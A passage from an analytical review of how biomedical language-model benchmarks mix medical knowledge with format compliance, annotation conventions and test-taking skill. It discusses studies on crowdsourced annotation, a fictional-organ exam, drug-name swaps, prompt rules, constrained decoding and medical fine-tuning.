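With a threshold of six votes, the crowd reached an F1 of 0.872 by exact matching (precision 0.862, recall 0.883). The team chose this threshold because it gave the best result on these same abstracts, so the figure is slightly inflated. A single worker averaged an F1 of 0.764. With a threshold of one vote, recall was 0.980, which means that for nearly every disease mention, at least one of the 15 workers had highlighted exactly the right words. Precision was only 0.436, because the workers also highlighted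 a great deal that the experts had not.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.58 on NCBI-disease. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4 worked on other abstracts from the collection, but it scored nearly 20 points lower than the average Mechanical Turk worker despite almost certainly having more medical knowledge. The workers had practised and had learned from feedback what the annotators wanted. I think this is some of the best evidence that a low score on this task needn't mean a lack of medical knowledge.

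The task may still require some medical knowledge. Most adults know that breast cancer is a disease, and words like "syndrome" mark many unfamiliar names as diseases. A survey found that 28% of the workers had a four-year degree and another 12% had a master's. Science was among the more common fields of work, but nobody tested the workers' medical knowledge.

The team also made the task easier. The original annotators had to match each mention to a concept in UMLS, the medical thesaurus, and sort it into one of four types, while the workers only highlighted the mentions. Matching probably requires more medical knowledge than highlighting, or at least a good search tool, so the result applies only to finding the names.

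Some of the remaining disagreements had little to do with medicine. In one sentence, 13 of the 15 workers highlighted "febrile convulsions", which the reference answers omit, although they include "benign familial infantile convulsions" elsewhere. In another, 11 workers highlighted "X-linked recessive Lesch-Nyhan syndrome", where the reference answers have only "Lesch-Nyhan syndrome". Good and colleagues point out that the reference answers often include such modifiers. They did not count how common these kinds of disagreements were.

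The result for disease names does not seem to be a fluke. Good and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhai and others, in which lay workers marked medication names in clinical trial announcements. With five workers per task, the F1 was 0.87 for the names and 0.96 for linking drugs to details such as the dose. Linking scored higher even though it sounds harder. If the text gives a dose right after a drug, a careful reader can connect the two without knowing what the drug does.

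### An exam about an organ that does not exist

Another way to remove medical knowledge is to ask about fictional medicine. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in total. The team then translated everything into French. The models taking the exam never saw the textbooks.

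They averaged 64%, compared with 25% for guessing. Two physicians who tried 100 of the English questions each got 27%. The physicians said that the questions relied on fictional terms and that they had mostly guessed.

To see where the models' points came from, the team removed the questions and gave DeepSeek-V3 only the four options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on complete questions, so it could get nearly half of its advantage over guessing from the options alone. Telling it to reason step by step barely changed either score but produced explanations the team could read. In some, the model reasoned that highly specific answers are often correct in exams. In others, it applied what is true of real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, or made up facts about the Glianorex. These explanations may not show how the model reached its answers, but the options-only score does not depend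 on them.

The physicians' 27% suggests that ordinary medical knowledge does not help much with these questions. But language models wrote both the right and the wrong options, and other language models may be good at telling which option came from a text and which ones were filler. Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions to limit this problem, and they argue that the physicians' low scores make it an unlikely explanation for the models' scores. I'm not convinced, since people may not notice patterns that a language model picks up easily. Questions written by human examiners might contain fewer such patterns.

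The study also compared the models' scores on the English Glianorex questions with their scores on MedQA, the exam benchmark. Models that scored higher on MedQA also tended to score higher on the Glianorex questions, and one score accounted for about 60% of the variation in the other. Since none of the models could have known the right answers about the Glianorex, this fits the idea that MedQA rankings partly reflect something other than knowledge of medical facts. It could be test-taking skill, or a general ability to reason and read closely, which is desirable in a medical model anyway.

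This is a multiple-choice exam, so its results are weak evidence about extraction, where there are no options to compare. They are more relevant to the sceptics' proposal to rely on exam questions, as CMB mostly does. If models can correctly answer well over half of the questions about an organ that does not exist, exam scores need as much scrutiny as extraction scores.

### Brand names in place of generic ones

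Researchers can also leave the medicine real and change only the drug names. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. Ibuprofen might become Advil. Two physicians removed questions in which the swap caused errors or ambiguity, and the correct answers stayed the same.

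Accuracy fell by 4% on average, with a range of 1% to 10%. Llama-3-70B, one of the better open models at the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. When asked directly, the larger models could match more than 97% of the brand names to their generic equivalents, so they mostly had the necessary fact but did not always use it within a longer question.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised test questions. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the benchmarks, and report overlap for 99% of MedQA test questions and 34% of MedMCQA test questions. The evidence for this explanation is weak. If memorisation caused the drop, it should be larger on MedQA, but it was larger on MedMCQA. The overlap figure may also be too high, because MedQA's long case descriptions contain many stock phrases about a patient of a certain age coming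 to the doctor. A simpler explanation is that brand names are rarer in training text, and translating them adds a step where the model can make a mistake.

Either way, the result supports the weak form of the sceptical claim. It also slightly supports the strong form, since the commercial models generally lost less than the others. But recognising brand names such as Advil is also medical knowledge, and useful to a doctor.

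### Trials of made-up treatments

Some newer tests replace real terms with invented ones. The closest to an extraction task is MedCounterFact, from Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. Each of its 203 questions comes with one or more reports of randomised trials. The model must say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with the comparison, or choose "uncertain". The team replaced the treatment's name throughout with an unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object, a toxic substance or a nonsense word such as "blirbex", and left the reports otherwise unchanged.

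Nine models gave largely the same answers as before. When the prompt encouraged scepticism, they chose "uncertain" more often, but no model's average increase reached 13 percentage points. Given trials of a "ladder" for patients with HIV, one model planned to subtract the standard group's percentage from the ladder group's. The models were more likely to choose "uncertain" without the trial reports, so they depended on the supplied text.

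Mo and colleagues are mainly concerned about safety, because a model that reports the benefits of mustard gas without objection could do harm. Their nonsense words are more useful for showing what a benchmark requires. If a model does about as well on trials of "blirbex" as on trials of a real drug, it doesn't need to know anything about the drug to answer the questions. It could score well by finding the two groups in the report and comparing their results.

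This removes only one piece of medical knowledge. The reports still name the disease, the outcome and usually the comparison treatment, and a reader needs some knowledge of trials to judge whether a difference is real. The model also answers with one of four labels, so the task does not test whether it can return the right words from the text.

### Invented names that still contain a clue

Invented drug names have their own problem, because a drug's name often indicates its type. Names ending in "-cillin" belong to antibiotics related to penicillin, and the World Health Organization standardises many such endings. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined real endings and other standard name parts with meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin", and also made names with no real part, such as "dimiglimto". Ten models had to choose a definition from four options,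 one of which was that the drug does not exist. The models chose the definition that matched the real ending much more often for names like "dimicillin" than for names like "dimiglimto".

To measure how much a model relies on the ending of a real name, the researchers compare the probability it gives to the right definition in different versions of the name:

affix score = (p[invented stem, real ending] − p[all invented]) / (p[real name] − p[all invented])

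Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the real name, 0.20 for a fully invented name, and 0.75 for an invented stem with the real ending. The ending's score is (0.75 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 0.79, so the ending alone produces most of the full name's effect. A similar score measures the stem's effect, and a third measures the effect that appears only when the real stem and ending occur together.

The researchers applied this to 653 real drugs. For 384 of them, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, did little better with the full real name than with an invented one. For another 120, it relied mainly on the name's ending. These shares ranged from 51% to 59% and from 12% to 18% depending on the task, according to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), a summary from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo.

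An ordinary accuracy score would not show whether a model relied on the ending of a drug's name or needed the whole name. OLMo picked the right definition 86.6% of the time for drugs where it relied on the ending, and 88.2% of the time for drugs where it needed the whole name. Both are medical knowledge in a sense, since pharmacists use the endings too. But someone who knows only that a drug is a penicillin can't tell how it differs from other penicillins, and Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending.

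A test with invented names therefore has to drop the real endings too, or it will keep some of the knowledge it is meant to remove.

### Replaced terms in extraction tasks

Extraction tests of this kind seem to be rare. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) altered the words in its test texts in three ways. BERT-type models lost an average of 31% to 43% of their original score, depending on the alteration. Models trained on biomedical text were more robust than general models, so exposure to the field's vocabulary may offer some protection.

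The design of *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) could be adapted to extraction tasks. The paper tests whether models can identify what kind of study an article describes. It replaces medical terms either with synonyms or with different concepts of the same type, such as another disease. The correct label does not change, because a randomised trial is still a randomised trial whichever disease it is about. In an extraction task, the correct answer would change predictably from the old disease to the new one.

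Even if the drug names were invented, the surrounding text would still help a model identify them as drugs. Models have mistaken Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs. Mo and colleagues attribute this finding to *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Accepting an invented name as a drug is alarming in a system that checks prescriptions, but it may be correct in an extraction task. If a note says that a patient takes 500 mg of dimiglimto twice a day, any attentive reader will mark dimiglimto as a drug. A model that found real drugs in such sentences but missed invented ones would be relying on familiar names. If it found both equally well, it would be showing that it can identify drugs by reading the context.

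## Extraction scores when instructions and output rules change

If researchers keep the model and the clinical text fixed and change only the instructions, the output format or the scoring rule, a change in the score can't come from a difference in how much medicine the model has learned. It may still come from medical information in the prompt, which prompts for extraction tasks often include.

### Definitions and rules in the prompt

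*Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, on texts about rare diseases. The model had to list mentions of one type at a time: rare diseases, other diseases, signs (which other people can observe) or symptoms (which only the patient feels). A mention counted only if it matched the reference exactly.

The basic prompt described the task and asked for a comma-separated list. A longer version added a definition of the type. The full version also added "disambiguation rules", which the team wrote after looking at frequent errors on separate validation texts. The F1 scores were as follows:

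| Type of mention | Basic prompt | With definition | With definition and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.614 | 0.587 | 0.702 |
| Other disease | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.314 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.309 | 0.278 |
| Symptom | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.230 |

For rare diseases, the full prompt raised recall from 0.463 to 0.576. Adding the definition alone lowered recall slightly, within the margin of error. The gain came with two rules that required the model to treat abbreviations as separate names and to leave out ordinary diseases. An instruction to leave things out is unlikely to raise recall, so the abbreviation rule probably accounts for most of the gain. That rule is purely a convention, since a doctor who knows that an abbreviation and a full name refer to the same disease might sensibly list it once.

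The extra instructions lowered the score for signs, possibly because the annotators did not always follow the definitions. In a training example that Xi and colleagues print, affected children may experience vomiting, refusal to eat, progressive lethargy and coma. The reference answer for symptoms is "refusal to eat, progressive lethargy". But other people can see a child refuse to eat, so a model that applied the prompt's definition correctly would label this a sign and be marked wrong.

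In *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built up their prompts in a similar way for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now well out of date. They used synthetic discharge summaries and reports of adverse events after vaccination. They added material from the annotation guidelines to a basic prompt, then added rules based on the models' errors. On the vaccine reports, GPT-4's F1 under lenient matching rose from 0.583 with the basic prompt to 0.660 with the guidelines and 0.686 with the error-based rules.

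Hu and colleagues take the benefit of the guidelines as a sign that medical knowledge is still critical. Their experiment can't establish this, because the guidelines mix medical knowledge with annotation rules. The guidelines for the discharge summaries define a medical problem as an observation thought to be abnormal or caused by a disease, which is at least partly medical. They also require the model to mark only complete noun phrases and adjective phrases, which is a grammatical rule. One of the error-based rules is that consultations do not count as tests, which physicians wouldn't learn from medical training.

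Adding the definitions and the conventions separately, as Xi and colleagues partly did, would help, but it would not completely separate medical knowledge from the ability to follow instructions. For example, their definition of a rare disease gives a threshold of 200,000 people in the United States, which a model can apply only if it already knows roughly how common each disease is.

### Worked examples and training on the benchmark's labels

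Examples can show a model what the annotators wanted without stating any rule. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the vaccine reports, GPT-4's lenient F1 was 0.295 higher than GPT-3.5's with the basic prompt. Adding the guidelines and error-based rules narrowed the gap to 0.255. Five worked examples then narrowed it to 0.060, mainly by raising GPT-3.5's score from 0.431 to 0.676.

Five examples teach little medicine, so most of GPT-4's original lead seems to have come from inferring what the task required. This supports the strong form of the sceptical claim, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models on a small dataset. On the discharge summaries, the same additions reduced the lead less, from 0.170 to 0.067.

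Xi and colleagues found that random examples improved GPT-4o's score for ordinary diseases only slightly, while examples similar to the test text raised it from 0.314 to 0.518. Similar texts may mention the same or related diseases, so the examples could supply vocabulary as well as conventions.

They also trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, on the dataset's 729 training documents. It beat the best result from prompting GPT-4o on all four types. For symptoms, F1 rose from 0.230 to 0.614, but this figure is uncertain because the test set has only 53 symptoms. GPT-4o-mini almost certainly knows less medicine than GPT-4o, so it probably improved mostly by learning these annotators' labeling conventions.

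Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, report an even larger effect of training on the labels. They tested nine open models on Japanese case reports with 113 entity categories, some of which depend on whether a finding belongs to the patient or someone else. Without examples, the models' lenient F1 ranged from 0.017 to 0.337. After training on 1,672 labelled sentences, it ranged from 0.833 to 0.914. One model rose from 0.025 to 0.899, overtaking two that had started at 0.150 and 0.235.

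Such training may also teach some medicine. The test sentences contain about 35 labelled mentions each, so the training set probably has tens of thousands, enough to teach a lot of vocabulary. Still, a ranking of the untrained models would mostly have reflected how well each handled an unfamiliar labelling scheme.

### Retrieved medical text

Researchers can also add medical knowledge directly, by retrieving relevant passages and putting them in the prompt. Nagar, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are not Zero-Shot Reasoners for Biomedical Information Extraction*, did this with PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia articles. Their models are now very old: Llama-2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and BioMistral-7B, which has extra training on biomedical text. They always combined retrieval with step-by-step reasoning, so the fair comparison is between reasoning with and without the retrieved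 text. For named entity recognition, span F1 in percent was as follows:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and PubMed | Reasoning and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 8.6 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| BioMistral-7B | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Reasoning slightly raised the largest model's extraction score and lowered the others'. Retrieval barely changed extraction scores, but on classification tasks it cut Llama-2-70B's score from 35.9 to about 16.

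Nagar and colleagues conclude that the knowledge stored in a model is the most important factor. They reason that retrieval and step-by-step prompts, which leave this knowledge unchanged, mostly fail to help, while the larger model, which can store more, does better. But a larger model also tends to read more accurately and follow instructions better, so its lead may not come from stored knowledge. The lead is also only about 2 points with the plain prompt, on tasks where specialised models can reach 90. BioMistral did worst despite its biomedical training, though it is built on a different base model.

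Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions retrieved from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. Adding two definitions to the full prompt lowered F1 for rare diseases by 0.108. Adding one raised F1 for signs by 0.030, the clearest benefit they found. They suggest that GPT-4o had already learned most of what the definitions contained, and that its main difficulty was marking the exact words.

If retrieval doesn't help, that is weak evidence that a task needs no medical knowledge, because the model may already have the knowledge or the search may have returned unhelpful passages. For instance, a model can't learn from the definition of a disease whether to include the word "severe" in front of its name.

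### Forcing the answer into a valid format

Constrained decoding tests format compliance more directly. As the model writes its answer one token at a time, the software blocks every token that would break the required format. If the format calls for one of ten labels, the model can write only one of those ten. Close to 100% of outputs should then be valid, and any remaining errors must have another cause.

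Nagar and colleagues used constrained decoding, so unreadable answers can't explain their span F1 of at most 10.6%. Han and colleagues ran nine models with and without constrained decoding, and in seven of them it changed lenient F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008. The best score without training on the labels was only about a third, far below the scores after training. On this task, then, the models had much more trouble finding the right content than producing a valid layout.

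The other two models write out their reasoning before they answer, which the required format prevented. One model's score fell from 0.150 to zero. When Han and colleagues let that model reason freely and constrained only the final answer, it scored 0.172, but it also had a higher token limit.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography Reports?* (Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses. Its 1,342 Portuguese reports sometimes include pressure measurements that show how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The model had to fill in ten fields, one for each of two measurements in five locations, and 86.4% of the fields should stay empty. The team separately scored whether the output had a valid format, whether the model detected which fields had a value, and whether the value was right.

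With no examples in the prompt and no constraints on decoding, Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-OSS and MedGemma had detection F1 scores of 0.874 to 0.880. Constrained decoding reduced GPT-OSS's score from 0.877 to 0.723 and MedGemma's from 0.880 to 0.517. The two models seem to have made different kinds of errors. Deleting every extracted number that did not occur in the report raised GPT-OSS's precision from 0.657 to 0.858, so many of its errors were numbers it had made up. MedGemma's precision rose only from 0.526 to 0.552, which suggests that it mostly put real numbers in the wrong fields.

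Because of these losses, constrained decoding is an imperfect way to remove the effect of format from a score. It guarantees a readable answer but can also change that answer. Results for MedLlama, a medical model, show why both format errors and task performance need reporting. All 1,342 of its unconstrained outputs had the wrong format. With constraints, the outputs were readable, but the model's best detection F1 was 0.286. The format errors had therefore hidden poor detection, although the constraints may have caused some of it.

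The same study included a baseline that used hand-written search patterns instead of a language model. It reached a detection F1 of 0.776, so much of this task consists of finding a number next to an expected term. The language models did better, partly because they could handle typing errors, such as converting "089" to 0.89. However, they converted ",099" to 0.099. A cardiologist would probably suspect that the writer meant 0.99, because a pressure ratio as low as 0.099 is hardly plausible. Medical knowledge would help in such cases, but they are too rare to affect the score much.

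*Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes* (Del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores, 2025) also scored format separately, using older Llama 2 and Mistral models. The prompts asked for diseases, symptoms and procedures either as three simple lists or as a more elaborate JSON structure. When asked for JSON, the instruction-tuned Mistral model gave at least one readable entity in 99% of documents, but its F1 was only 0.100. CodeLlama, which has extra training on code, gave readable answers in 99% of documents with the simple lists and 16% with JSON.

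The output format also affected how many entities the models found. Mixtral, the best of them, mentioned 43% of the reference entities when it could answer freely, 37% with the simple lists and 19% with JSON. These figures ignore layout and entity type, so strict parsing does not explain the differences.

### Answers that run out of room

A limit on answer length can matter more than the answer's format. Han and colleagues first allowed their trained models 900 tokens per answer. With every model, the answers for at least 79 of the 433 test sentences reached this limit, and those sentences contained about half of the reference entities. The eight larger models scored between 0.817 and 0.830, just below two BERT models at 0.836 and 0.841. The limit did not apply to the BERT models because they label the words of the input directly.

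When the team raised the output limit to 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same eight models scored between 0.882 and 0.914, and all of them beat BERT. The limit had determined which kind of model scored higher, though it is unrelated to medicine or even to following instructions. It had also hidden some of the differences between the chat models, whose scores were further apart once they could finish their answers.

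### Strict and lenient scoring

Researchers can also score the same model output in different ways. Hu and colleagues report both exact and lenient (or "relaxed") matching. BioClinicalBERT and the CRF, an older statistical model that uses simple features of words, were both trained on the dataset's labels. With the full prompt and five examples, the F1 scores on the discharge summaries were as follows.

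| Model | Exact | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.785 | 0.901 |
| GPT-4 | 0.593 | 0.861 |
| CRF | 0.584 | 0.758 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.493 | 0.794 |

BioClinicalBERT's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 0.192 under exact matching to 0.040 under relaxed matching, so about four-fifths of it came from differences in entity boundaries. GPT-3.5 scores below the CRF under exact matching but above it under relaxed matching. These results fit the strong form of the sceptical claim, at least for comparisons between models trained on the labels and models that weren't. GPT-4 stays ahead of GPT-3.5 under both rules.

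Many of the boundary errors were about whether to include "the" in "the study drug" or "another large" in "another large stroke". *ClinicalEncoder26AM* (2026), which describes a model for extracting entities in seven European languages, calls such boundaries "always a bit arbitrary" and therefore emphasises a score based on overlapping characters.

Even with relaxed matching, scores still depend on some conventions. GPT models often marked "a blood sugar level of 40" as a medical problem. Hu and colleagues consider this label clinically meaningful, but it did not fit the definitions used for scoring.

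More recent models still lose many points to strict matching. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, tested GPT-5.4 and four open models on 52 research articles, nine of them medical. On tasks that combine details such as the study population, its size and its location, the average F1 was 20.7 when only exact matches counted, 42.7 when answers could contain extra detail, and 71.3 when they could also leave some out. Another language model did the matching and agreed with human judges in 85% of the cases where the humans agreed with each other.

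The most lenient score may not be the fairest. If a study covered children aged 5 to 18, the answer "children" is true but may be too vague for someone combining the results of several trials. For a blood pressure or a drug dose, an approximate answer is wrong. Strict scoring measures a useful skill when the missing words carry information the reader needs, but otherwise it measures an annotator's habit.

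*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) raises a similar problem in matching terms to standard medical concepts. The paper, which tests models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, notes that a term may have several valid matches. Exact-match scores may therefore depend more on the annotators' conventions than on whether the model understood the term.

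### Finding the phrases and naming their types

Named entity recognition requires a model to find the right phrases and decide what type each one is. In *GLiNER-BioMed*, Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2026) separated these steps for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical chat model, on eight datasets. Its F1 was 36.3% when it had to do both, but it scored 78.6% when they gave it the correct phrases and asked only for the types. They conclude that the model has most of the knowledge it needs to classify medical terms but has trouble finding them in the text.

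The model must have scored low on the full task because it missed phrases, marked too many or gave them the wrong type. The scoring accepted any overlap, so misplaced boundaries couldn't have caused the low score.

However, the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the model knows. It scored 100% on NCBI-disease when given the phrases, but that dataset has only one type, so the model had no choice to make. Supplying the phrases also shows the model which words the annotators considered medical entities, and recognising an unfamiliar disease name as a disease takes some knowledge. Results from datasets with more types are more convincing, such as N2C2, which covers drugs and details like their dose and frequency. The score there rose from 24% to 82%.

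On CADEC, a collection of patients' posts about medicines, the score rose only from 26% to 33%. Nearly all of the remaining errors came from the model labelling adverse drug events as symptoms. Feeling sick after taking a tablet is a symptom that may also be an adverse drug event, so the model's label is often medically correct but still earns no credit.

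## Comparing models with more medical training and models with more instruction training

Besides changing the prompt, researchers can give a model more medical text or more instruction tuning and see which raises its score more. If the sceptics are right about extraction, instruction tuning should help a lot and medical text only a little. But the two kinds of training are hard to separate, because sets of medical questions also teach a model how to answer questions, and instructions for medical tasks also teach it some medicine.

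### Training on other extraction tasks

GatorTronLlama is Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, trained further on more than 100 billion words of clinical text from the University of Florida's health system. It should know the vocabulary of hospital notes about as well as any model of its size. Yet in *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (Peng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), it scored an average exact-match F1 of 0.016 when asked to extract clinical concepts without being given any examples.

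The model was then trained on instructions for three extraction datasets and tested on a fourth, with each of the four serving as the test set in turn. One dataset covers drugs and their side effects, one covers chest X-ray reports, and two cover social circumstances such as employment and substance use. The training raised the average F1 on the unseen dataset to 0.360. For relations between concepts, such as which dose belongs to which drug, F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.315.

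A score of 0.016 can hardly measure what this model knew about medicine. It had learned to continue clinical text, and it probably did not return the kind of list the scorer expected. But the extra training also gave the model tens of thousands of labelled concepts, and the two datasets on social circumstances overlap, so training on each helped prepare the model for the other. Training on extraction tasks from outside medicine, such as finding company names in news reports, would have given a cleaner test.

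Peng and colleagues also trained the models on a few samples from the fourth dataset. With five samples, the version that had already trained on the other three datasets scored 0.735. Judging by the gaps they report, the version without that training scored a little over 0.6. Five samples from the fourth dataset therefore improved the model more than three whole datasets of other clinical text did. Like worked examples in a prompt, the samples probably taught it more about the annotators' conventions than about medicine.

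When the models trained on a dataset's full training set, earlier exposure to medical text made almost no difference. The table compares two pairs of models of similar size and design, with F1 averaged over five datasets for concepts and four for relations:

| Model | Large-scale clinical pretraining | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | No | 0.874 | 0.833 |
| GatorTron-base | Yes | 0.877 | 0.832 |
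| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| GatorTronLlama | Yes | 0.898 | 0.898 |

Recasting the task as question answering had a larger effect. The biggest GatorTron model scored 0.881 on concepts when it labelled each word, and 0.895 when it answered questions such as which drugs the note mentions. On relations, its score rose from 0.838 to 0.866 with the same change. The training method changed at the same time, so the question format may not account for all of the improvement.

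These averages could still hide some benefit from medical text. In Kim and Kang's tests, BioBERT's advantage over BERT was mostly on disease names absent from the training set, and these names count for little in an overall score.

### Guessing from the permitted answers

Instruction tuning can raise a score without teaching a model to do the task. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), Po-Nien Kung and Nanyun Peng cut the definitions of general, non-medical tasks down to the information about permitted outputs. Models trained on these shortened definitions did about as well as models trained on the full ones.

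They also compared instruction tuning with guessing at random from the permitted outputs. When training data were scarce, the tuned model got 43% of classification answers exactly right, random guessing got 42.6%, and T5, the model they started from, got 30%. Learning which answers were allowed could therefore account for nearly all of the tuned model's advantage over T5.

On a test with k equally common answers, a model that gives readable answers to a share v of the questions, but only guesses, should score v/k. On a four-option exam, training that raises v from 0.3 to 1 lifts the score from 7.5% to 25% without adding any knowledge of the subject. Studies of instruction tuning ought to report v/k as a knowledge-free baseline.

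Guessing can't explain the rise to 0.360 in concept extraction, because a hospital note contains far too many possible phrases. It could explain some of the rise in relation extraction, where Peng and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether "Metformin" and "daily" belong together. If one candidate pair in five were a real relation, answering yes every time would give a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. Peng and colleagues do not report the score for always answering yes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required reading the notes.

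### Meditron's unreadable answers

Meditron-7B is Llama 2 with further training on medical articles and clinical guidelines, but no instruction tuning. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) compared it with four small, instruction-tuned general models. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, with every question worded five ways.

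On PubMedQA, 99% of Meditron's replies were unreadable. This benchmark provides the abstract of a research article and asks a question to be answered with yes, no or maybe. These failures are a poor measure of Meditron's medical knowledge, particularly because the evidence is in the abstract.

The test setup probably contributed to Meditron's unreadable replies. The software stopped each reply after 10 tokens, and a parser then searched for the first "yes", "no" or "maybe". A model that has only learned to continue text might restate the question first and reach the limit before answering. Hariprasad acknowledges that the limit cut off some replies, and gives examples from another model, Phi-3 Mini. A longer limit might have made more of Meditron's replies readable, so the 99% figure is specific to this setup.

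Hariprasad concludes that medical knowledge and instruction following are separate requirements, and that Meditron has the first without the second. The results support only part of this, because Meditron did poorly on the two exam benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, even when its unreadable replies are excluded. About 23% of its replies on MedQA and 22% on MedMCQA were unreadable. Dividing its average accuracy by the share of readable replies gives about 31% on MedQA and 34% on MedMCQA, where guessing would give 25%. The same calculation gives 46% and 53% for Llama 3.2, a general model less than half Meditron's size.

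It is doubtful whether Meditron was answering the questions at all. Its consistency scores imply that when a question was reworded, about 98% of its readable answers matched its most common answer to that question. A model that nearly always wrote the same letter would also show high agreement and near-chance accuracy. The parser may have contributed to this pattern, because it took the first standalone A, B, C or D as the answer. A reply starting "A 23-year-old man" would apparently count as option A.

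In any case, the experiment can't isolate the effect of medical training, because it did not include Llama 2 itself.

### Medical models and the models they came from

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven medical language models with its base model, the general model that its developers had trained further on medical text. The comparison used 13 sets of mostly exam-style questions.

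They took care not to favour either side. For each model and question set, they tried 110 combinations of prompt layout and worked examples on separate validation questions, then used the best one for the test. They counted a win or a loss only if resampling the test questions showed that the difference was unlikely to be chance. They also ran the tests with constrained decoding, so that a model could answer only with one of the option letters. With three worked examples in the prompt, the results were as follows:

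| How the models answered | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Option letters only | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |

Constrained decoding removed more than half of the medical models' losses, which suggests that many came from how the models wrote their answers. But it did not increase their wins. If format errors had been hiding a lot of useful knowledge added by medical training, some of those losses should have become wins. Most seem to have become ties instead.

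Careless comparisons had made medical training look much better. The medical models' win rate without worked examples rose from 9.4% to 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or loss. Part of that increase comes from removing ties, because two equally good models would then each win about half the time.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier study, covering ten medical models and adding eight datasets based on clinical notes. The tasks include judging whether a patient has diabetes and working out what an abbreviation stands for. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 27% of comparisons and worse in 57%. These percentages come from only 30 comparisons, because the notes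 in five of the datasets were too long to use with examples.

Some apparent effects of medical training in this study were probably effects of instruction training. Without examples, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B beat their base model, Llama-2-70B, on six and seven of the eight datasets respectively, sometimes by around 20 points. But Llama-2-70B had no instruction tuning, while both medical models had trained on material that included conversations. Jeong and colleagues point out that this comparison may therefore overestimate the gains. When examples showed the base model what to do, Clinical-Camel did not beat it on any of the three datasets the researchers could still use.

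BioMedGPT-LM-7B shows the opposite problem. When it could answer freely, it scored lower than its base model on all eight datasets, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. With constrained decoding, it scored higher on four, the same on one and lower on three. The first result alone would suggest that medical training had made the model much worse.

The comparison was fairest after both models in each pair had been trained further on the dataset's own examples, because both should by then have learned the expected answer format. On exam-style questions, the medical models then won 54% of comparisons and lost none, although their average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. On the clinical notes, 91% of comparisons were ties. Training on medical text therefore helped a little on questions that tested medical knowledge and hardly at all when the answer was in a note.

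Sceptics would expect this result, but it has other possible explanations. The medical models had trained mainly on published articles, which are not much like hospital notes. All the models also did well on the notes after training, which left less room for medical text to help.

### Losses on clinical documents

Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* They compared 12 medical models with their base models on six tasks that use clinical documents or patients' questions. Nine of the 12 medical models had lower average scores than their base models on the three tasks with short inputs. Eleven scored lower on at least one task, and four scored lower on all six. However, earlier results from multiple-choice exams were available for nine of the 12 models, and eight of those nine had improved on the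 exams.

The size of the decline depended heavily on the task. The seven medical models based on Llama 3 or 3.1 lost an average of 5 points on MedNLI, the test with short statements about a patient's history, and 17 points on LongHealth, which asks about long records of fictional patients. One part of LongHealth checks whether a model recognises that the records do not contain the answer. Med42-70B scored 79 points lower on that part than its base model.

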